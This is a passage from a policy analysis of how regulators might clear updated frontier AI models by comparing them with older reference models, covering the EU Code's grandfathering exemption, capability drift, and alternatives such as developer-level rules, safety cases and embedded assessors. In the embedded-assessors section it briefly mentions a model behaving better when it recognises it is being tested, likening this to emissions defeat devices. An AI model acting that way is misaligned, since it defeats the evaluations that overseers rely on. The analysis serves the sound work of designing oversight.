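The exemption treats all the models on the market at the time alike, although their developers had tested them to very different degrees. These models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic had published a long system card for Opus 4 and added stricter safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, hours before the Commission published the Code.

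A cut-off on the day of publication also gives companies a reason to hurry products to market. Congress avoided this with tobacco by choosing a date more than two years before the law passed. There is no evidence that any developer rushed a model out to qualify under the Code, and competition is enough to explain the timing of these releases.

The exemption has no end date, and the old model doesn't have to be on sale when the developer uses it as a reference. A developer that withdraws a model in early 2027, before the transition ends, would probably never have to assess that model under the Act, but under the appendix's wording it could still compare new versions with the withdrawn model.

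### How much does the exemption still matter?

The exemption matters much less than it did in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than o3 or Claude Opus 4, especially at hacking, so none of them could meet the Code's benchmark condition for cyberattacks.

Smaller models could meet it more easily, but many of them don't need the exemption, because a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations generally has no duties for systemic risk. That leaves a fairly narrow group of models that are large enough to have those duties but no more dangerous than a model from mid-2025. That group might include a repaired version of an old model or a large model from a developer well behind the leaders.

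The exemption could still cause problems in three ways:

- **Manipulation.** Because each risk has its own comparison, a much more capable model could fail the one for cyberattacks and still pass for large-scale manipulation, where quick benchmarks are probably less informative.
- **Safeguards.** A version that resists misuse only as well as a 2025 model could pass, even if the developer's newer products resist it much better.
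- **Retesting.** Better prompts and tools can draw more ability out of an old model than its developer found in 2025. Testing both versions with today's methods is the fair comparison, but it may raise the permitted score above anything that assessors considered at the time.

In each case the main loss would be the guaranteed testing by outsiders, since the developer still has to run its own evaluations.

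### The case for grandfathering

The usual argument is fairness, since a company that released a product lawfully could not have designed it to meet rules that didn't exist. Some failures are also impossible to correct later, for example if a developer kept no record of where its training data came from. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines don't require developers to retrain older models, or make them unlearn data, where that isn't feasible, but developers must disclose and justify any missing information.

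Shortly before the guidelines were published, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that the transition should cover every modified version of an old model, whoever made it. The firm called it "farcical" to regulate a minor tweak to an exempt model. It added that a company can't properly document its changes to a model whose developer has published no documentation, and that the burden would fall heavily on small businesses.

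These are good arguments about small changes, and the Commission's one-third threshold largely addresses them. They are much weaker when a company adds 40 percent to a model's original training computation. Simmons & Simmons objected that any line between minor and major changes would be arbitrary, but a somewhat arbitrary line is better than exempting a model that has changed almost completely.

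Removing a model can also disrupt the people who rely on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Businesses that have built products on a particular model would have more to lose than those users if a regulator suddenly took it off the market.

Regulators also have limited capacity, and a backlog formed when thousands of tobacco applications arrived at once. This argument is weaker for frontier AI. According to Clifford Chance, the Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Those companies do most of the assessment themselves. Expert evaluators are scarce, but a two-year transition gives them time to work through a few dozen models.

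### The case against it

Grandfathering can reward companies for keeping old products. US clean air law set stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found in 1993 that such rules led utilities to keep old plants longer, but found no significant effect on emissions. The EU's exemption for high-risk systems creates a similar incentive. A vendor could stay exempt by selling one unit just before the deadline and then avoiding any significant redesign, even one that would make the system fairer or more accurate.

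The incentive is probably weak for frontier models, because customers quickly move to better ones. OpenAI gave up any transitional protection when it trained GPT-5.2 as a new model, 20 months before the protection would have expired.

Using untested models as references is the more serious problem, because a new model could then be approved for resembling one that nobody has properly assessed. Most arguments for grandfathering, such as fairness and continuity, justify only letting people keep using the old model.

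Congress made old devices into predicates to help competitors, but the Code doesn't serve that purpose. A developer can use another company's model as a reference only if it knows enough about that model. The Code presumes that it does if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A new entrant would rarely have that information for a competitor's model, and would have to show that it knew enough without it. In practice, the exemption mainly helps companies that already had a model on sale in July 2025.

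Removing the exemption would also add little work. A developer that wanted to use o3 as a reference would have to assess it only once, and could then compare any number of later versions with it. If a developer doesn't think the old model justifies that work, the model probably isn't very useful as a reference.

### Models that nobody can recall

A regulator has little control over whether an old model stays in use once its weights have been published. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, and Meta released those of Llama 4 that April. The EU could order a company to stop distributing such a model, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded, and could remove the safeguards or train the model further.

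A regulator can still refuse to accept these models as references. Developers may object that a new model adds no danger if it is no more capable than one anyone can download. This is partly true of misuse, since an attacker could use the older model instead. But the new model might be easier to use, reach far more people or behave worse unprompted. If regulators accepted the argument every time, the most dangerous model ever published would set the standard for all the others.

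## What rules could limit drift, and is there a better alternative?

A regulator that accepts only thoroughly tested reference models must still decide how far later versions may differ from them. The choice of rule can greatly change how much drift is allowed within a year.

### One model over twelve updates

Suppose a developer updates a fully assessed model every month, and each update raises the model's score on a test of hacking ability by one point. The margin is two points, so a version passes if it scores no more than two points above its reference model. For simplicity, assume that the scores have no measurement error.

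Under rolling comparison, each version is only one point above the last, so it passes. After a year the score has risen by 12 points without another full assessment. Under a fixed anchor, updates 1 and 2 pass, but update 3 is three points above the anchor and needs a full assessment. If assessors approve it, it becomes the new anchor, and updates 6, 9 and 12 need full assessments for the same reason. A compromise is to keep rolling comparison but require a full assessment every six months, at updates 6 and 12.

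Suppose also that a comparison costs one unit of evaluators' time and causes no delay, while a full assessment costs ten units and holds up the update for 30 days. The 30 days come from the US executive order of June 2026 on frontier models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers would give the government access for up to that long before releasing a model to trusted partners. The table adds up the waiting time of all the updates in the year:

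| Rule | Full assessments | Largest rise above the last fully assessed version | Total delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling comparison | 0 | 12 points | None | 12 |
| Rolling comparison, with a full assessment every six months | 2 | 5 points | 60 days | 30 |
| Fixed anchor | 4 | 2 points | 120 days | 52 |
| Full assessment of every update | 12 | 0 points | 360 days | 120 |

Under any of these rules, the model's capability score can still rise 12 points over the year, provided that any full assessments find the risk acceptable. The rules differ in how far the public version's score can exceed that of the last version assessors examined thoroughly.

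The six-month rule is cheaper than the fixed anchor and causes half the delay, but how well it limits drift depends on how fast the model changes. If each update added two points, every version would still pass a rolling comparison, and the public version could get ten points ahead of the last fully assessed version before the next full assessment. The fixed anchor would require a full assessment at every second update and keep that gap to two points.

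If the score stopped rising, the anchor would never require another full assessment, even if attackers had found new ways to misuse the model. A time limit would still require one, so a regulator should use both rules. In the original example, adding a six-month limit to the fixed anchor would require no extra assessments, because full assessments already happen every three months.

Real tests are noisy, so the fixed anchor would be stricter in practice than in the table. Update 2 is right at the margin, so it would usually fail, and the developer would need six or more full assessments a year instead of four.

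The regulator also needs a ceiling on the score. Suppose assessors approve update 9 but conclude that a score ten points above the original would be dangerous. With a two-point margin, updates 10 and 11 would still pass. The margin has to shrink as the score approaches the dangerous level, as it does in the nuclear guidance on radiation doses.

### Further safeguards

A regulator could add several other rules, each of which addresses a different failure:

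| Safeguard | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Comparing each version with the best earlier one as well as the anchor | Losing improvements made since the anchor |
| Limiting the number of versions cleared in a row | Drift in properties that the comparison doesn't measure |
| Withdrawing clearance when a reference model fails | Flaws that later versions inherited |
| Approving a plan of changes in advance | Delays to routine updates, and pass marks chosen after the results are in |
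| Releasing a version in stages | Faults that appear only in real use |
| Monitoring after release | New attacks, new uses and harm that builds up slowly |

Another rule would compare each new version with the best earlier one, which is the most resistant version for a safeguard such as resistance to attack, and the least capable version, usually the original, for a dangerous capability such as hacking. But if the regulator always compared hacking ability with the original's, every update after the second would need a full assessment, even if assessors had just approved a higher score. For dangerous capabilities, the regulator should therefore compare new versions only with those since the last full assessment, including the version assessed. For safeguards, it should keep comparing them with all earlier versions.

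Developers might also try to accumulate approvals without improving their models. Feng and colleagues, who simulated approval policies for medical AI, point out that a manufacturer could do this by alternating between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. Their policy with rewards therefore gives credit only for a model that tests show to be better than the last one credited.

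**Chain length.** If the regulator allowed only three comparisons in a row, rolling comparison in the example would require full assessments at updates 4, 8 and 12. The largest gap would be three points, but the rule would allow up to six, since each of the three versions could use its whole margin. A full assessment that is broader than the comparisons could also catch unmeasured changes, such as growing sycophancy. But a developer could bundle many changes into each release to make the chain last longer, or delay a useful repair to avoid using up one of its three comparisons. The regulator could make such delays less likely by not counting urgent repairs.

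**Withdrawal.** Suppose someone finds a flaw in update 3 after the developer has released update 5. With a fixed anchor, the regulator knows at once that the clearances of updates 4 and 5 relied on update 3. It also has to recheck any later anchor, because a full assessment can miss the same flaw twice.

Withdrawing a product is usually harder than refusing to approve it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that FDA's ability to act and its record of success drop significantly once a product is on the market. But governments can act fast against a hosted AI model. In June 2026 the US government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Brennan Center (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the government had caused models to be withheld and then re-released, without anyone knowing what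 made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A rule that stated the grounds for withdrawal in advance would avoid much of this uncertainty.

**Change plans.** A plan for the monthly updates could state the expected gain, fix the test and its scoring, and require a full assessment once the total change exceeded two points. Without a limit on the total change, the regulator would be approving the drift in advance. Feng and colleagues note that a company has good reason to list as wide a range of changes as FDA will allow, so reviewers would have to reject vague plans.

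**Staged release.** RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government. OpenAI did so under government pressure and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. A small first group can reveal a fault before millions of people encounter it. But vetted organizations are unlikely to attack a model's safeguards, or confide in it as some members of the public do. Staged release also does little about drift, because each monthly step would seem normal to people who had used the previous version.

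A regulator can't rely on companies' promises to do studies later. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites research on drugs that FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator could refuse to clear a developer's next version until the developer had done the monitoring it promised for the last one.

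### Is approval the right model?

A comparison route is most valuable to a developer that would otherwise need a regulator's approval, so the objections to approval matter here too. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing plus a regulator's power to veto a product. The two strengthen each other, because a company that can't sell without test results has a strong reason to do the tests properly. In medicine, a company also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since the newest products tend to earn the most and all need approval.

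Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI is ready for this kind of regulation. A drug regulator deals with an identifiable molecule, knows to look for harms such as liver damage, and can observe the trials. Developers and their customers can both modify an AI model, which makes it hard to define a new one. Carpenter and Ezell note that a model nearly identical to an existing one might not count as new. In one of their scenarios, the regulator makes an informed decision about the original model but never sees the modified one. Clearance by comparison is especially vulnerable to this because it depends on the regulator learning about each change.

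Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles to approval to be enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Comparing a new model with an older one doesn't avoid the second obstacle, since a strict margin on a poor indicator gives little protection. Carpenter and Ezell still leave open the possibility of approval later. US drug law began in 1906 without a veto over most medicines, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. They suggest that AI regulators could also learn from lighter rules first, but admit that the worst harms might happen before regulators have learned enough.

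In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) is more optimistic and proposes a process modeled on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan tests for each one. The developer would run the tests after training, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them, perhaps without revealing beforehand which ones.

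Salvador treats changes differently before and after approval. If a developer fine-tunes its model during the review, it has to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests it has already done. If it fine-tunes an approved model to counter a newly found threat, it only has to notify the regulator, and the model stays on the market while evaluators run a sample of tests. The lighter rule makes sense for urgent repairs, but fine-tuning can have the same side effects after approval as before.

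Under Salvador's plan, certificates would not need regular renewal. The main protection against drift would be periodic tests that use the best available methods to draw out a model's abilities. In the monthly example, these tests should reveal the 12-point rise, but the regulator would still need a rule for when a rise requires a new certificate. Salvador also considers it a serious unsolved problem that a developer could get one model approved and deploy another.

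The AI Now Institute doesn't take a position on whether AI needs a new agency, and calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor". It argues that FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the general models underneath them, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause. It also argues that a major benefit of FDA review is the knowledge it produced, since companies had to investigate how their drugs worked to sell them. This is a good reason not to make comparison the normal route for AI, because a developer that only has to show similarity has little incentive to discover anything new about its model.

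The debate became much less theoretical in 2026. The June executive order describes its framework as voluntary and, according to Taft, says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without existing statutory authority or a new law. But critics on both the left and the right say that the government created a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress makes this argument from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the Foundation for American Innovation makes it from the right in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

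CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalized the framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, the public still didn't know which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who control market access could use that power to demand changes in what models say.

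A published comparison rule would partly answer these critics. Officials would find it harder to delay an update for unrelated reasons if it met a stated margin. They would still have wide discretion over the first full assessment, which most of the criticism is about.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

One alternative is to regulate large developers instead of asking whether each version is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, with coverage based, for example, on spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

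Under one version of the proposal, a developer would regularly report major new capabilities and dangerous propensities in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision "likely to involve a substantial capability gain" or a substantial added risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

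The proposal removes the need to define a new model. If the developer in the monthly example reported every three months, each report would cover a rise of three points, whether it had released three models or changed one model three times. But the developer would still have to decide whether three points was a "major" gain. If it judged each report against the one before, it could decide every time that the gain was not major, and the model would drift just as it does under rolling comparison. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new capabilities would remain difficult.

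The proposal covers some dangers that a comparison of two versions would miss. Suppose a developer has a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own comparison, even though the two together could help someone make a weapon. A comparison would also miss a developer's failure to protect a secret training method from theft, because that danger isn't tied to any particular version.

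Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if dangerous properties bring a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. Clearance by comparison creates a similar incentive, because a developer that finds more differences between two versions has more to explain. Requiring every large developer to file regular reports would weaken that incentive, though a developer could still prefer to have little to report.

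A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies too small for the law to cover, and Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer to it.

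Rules for developers can also be set at almost any level of strictness, from requiring published reports to conducting inspections like those at nuclear plants. California's SB 53 is toward the lighter end. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims, and says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Without capable evaluators, a law like this leaves developers to judge each change almost entirely on their own.

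### Keeping a safety argument up to date

Another option is to maintain a written argument that the model is safe and revise it whenever the model changes. Engineers already do this for aircraft, submarines and railways. As Salvador explains, one common method, Goal Structuring Notation, sets out the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence for each at the bottom.

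For example, the main claim might be that a model won't enable a major cyberattack. Three smaller claims could support it: the model can't complete certain steps of an attack, a filter blocks most requests for help, and staff would notice repeated attempts. If the developer changes the filter, it has to test the filter again. If it gives the model a tool for running code, it has to retest whether the model can complete the attack steps and whether the filter still works.

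This approach can be more efficient than a fixed anchor because it takes into account how close the model is to danger, not just how far it has moved. Suppose the argument in the monthly example holds as long as the score is no more than eight points above the original. The argument would cover the first eight updates, and only update 9 would require a new one. The developer would then do one full assessment in the year instead of four. But the public version would be up to eight points above the last fully assessed version, so a mistake in setting the limit could cause serious harm.

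Judging a change now means deciding which claims it affects. This is fairly easy for a change to a filter or tool, but much harder for a change to training. Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code wouldn't have known beforehand that they needed to retest its answers about unrelated subjects. After a change to training data or rewards, a developer should therefore assume that every claim about the model's behavior needs new evidence.

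Someone also has to review each revision of the argument. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, it said it would revise the review again if Anthropic published changes to the argument that materially affected METR's opinion. METR therefore had to judge whether a change was material, much as a device maker judges a change to its product. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model, so someone also had to compare other models with Opus 4.6 to decide which ones were covered.

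### Assessors inside the company

Independent assessors could instead work inside a developer, as examiners do at large banks, and watch its models change. Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot by METR that examined the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered the month from February 16 to March 16 and assessed the companies' use of agents instead of clearing one model at a time.

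An assessor who tracked the score in the monthly example would see the 12-point rise under any comparison rule. Assessors could also read the developer's change log, talk to the engineers and examine models that only staff use. They would avoid a weakness of nearly every other approach, which is having to wait for the developer to decide that a change is worth reporting.

People inside a company sometimes know about problems that tests miss. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Salvador recounts that regulators learned of this in 2015, when an employee defied instructions and told them. An AI model that behaves better when it recognizes a test presents a similar problem, and assessors who could see how it behaves in ordinary use would be more likely to notice.

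This approach still requires someone to decide which changes matter, but it gives that decision to assessors who are more independent than the developer. How independent they remain depends on who pays them, who can end their access, and what they may publish. They may also come to share the views of the people they work with every day. Unless a law gives them or a regulator the power to stop a release, a developer can ignore their advice.

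Close supervision can also require many people. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are far fewer frontier developers than banks, but few people have the skills to assess their models. Close supervision can fail too. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

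Embedded assessors would be most useful for changes that test scores measure poorly, such as a new reward signal or a combination of updates that each looked harmless alone. A regulator could require a full assessment whenever a version moved too far from its fixed anchor or the assessors asked for one. That way, the developer could not avoid a review just by passing the tests, and the assessors could not waive one just because they trusted the developer.
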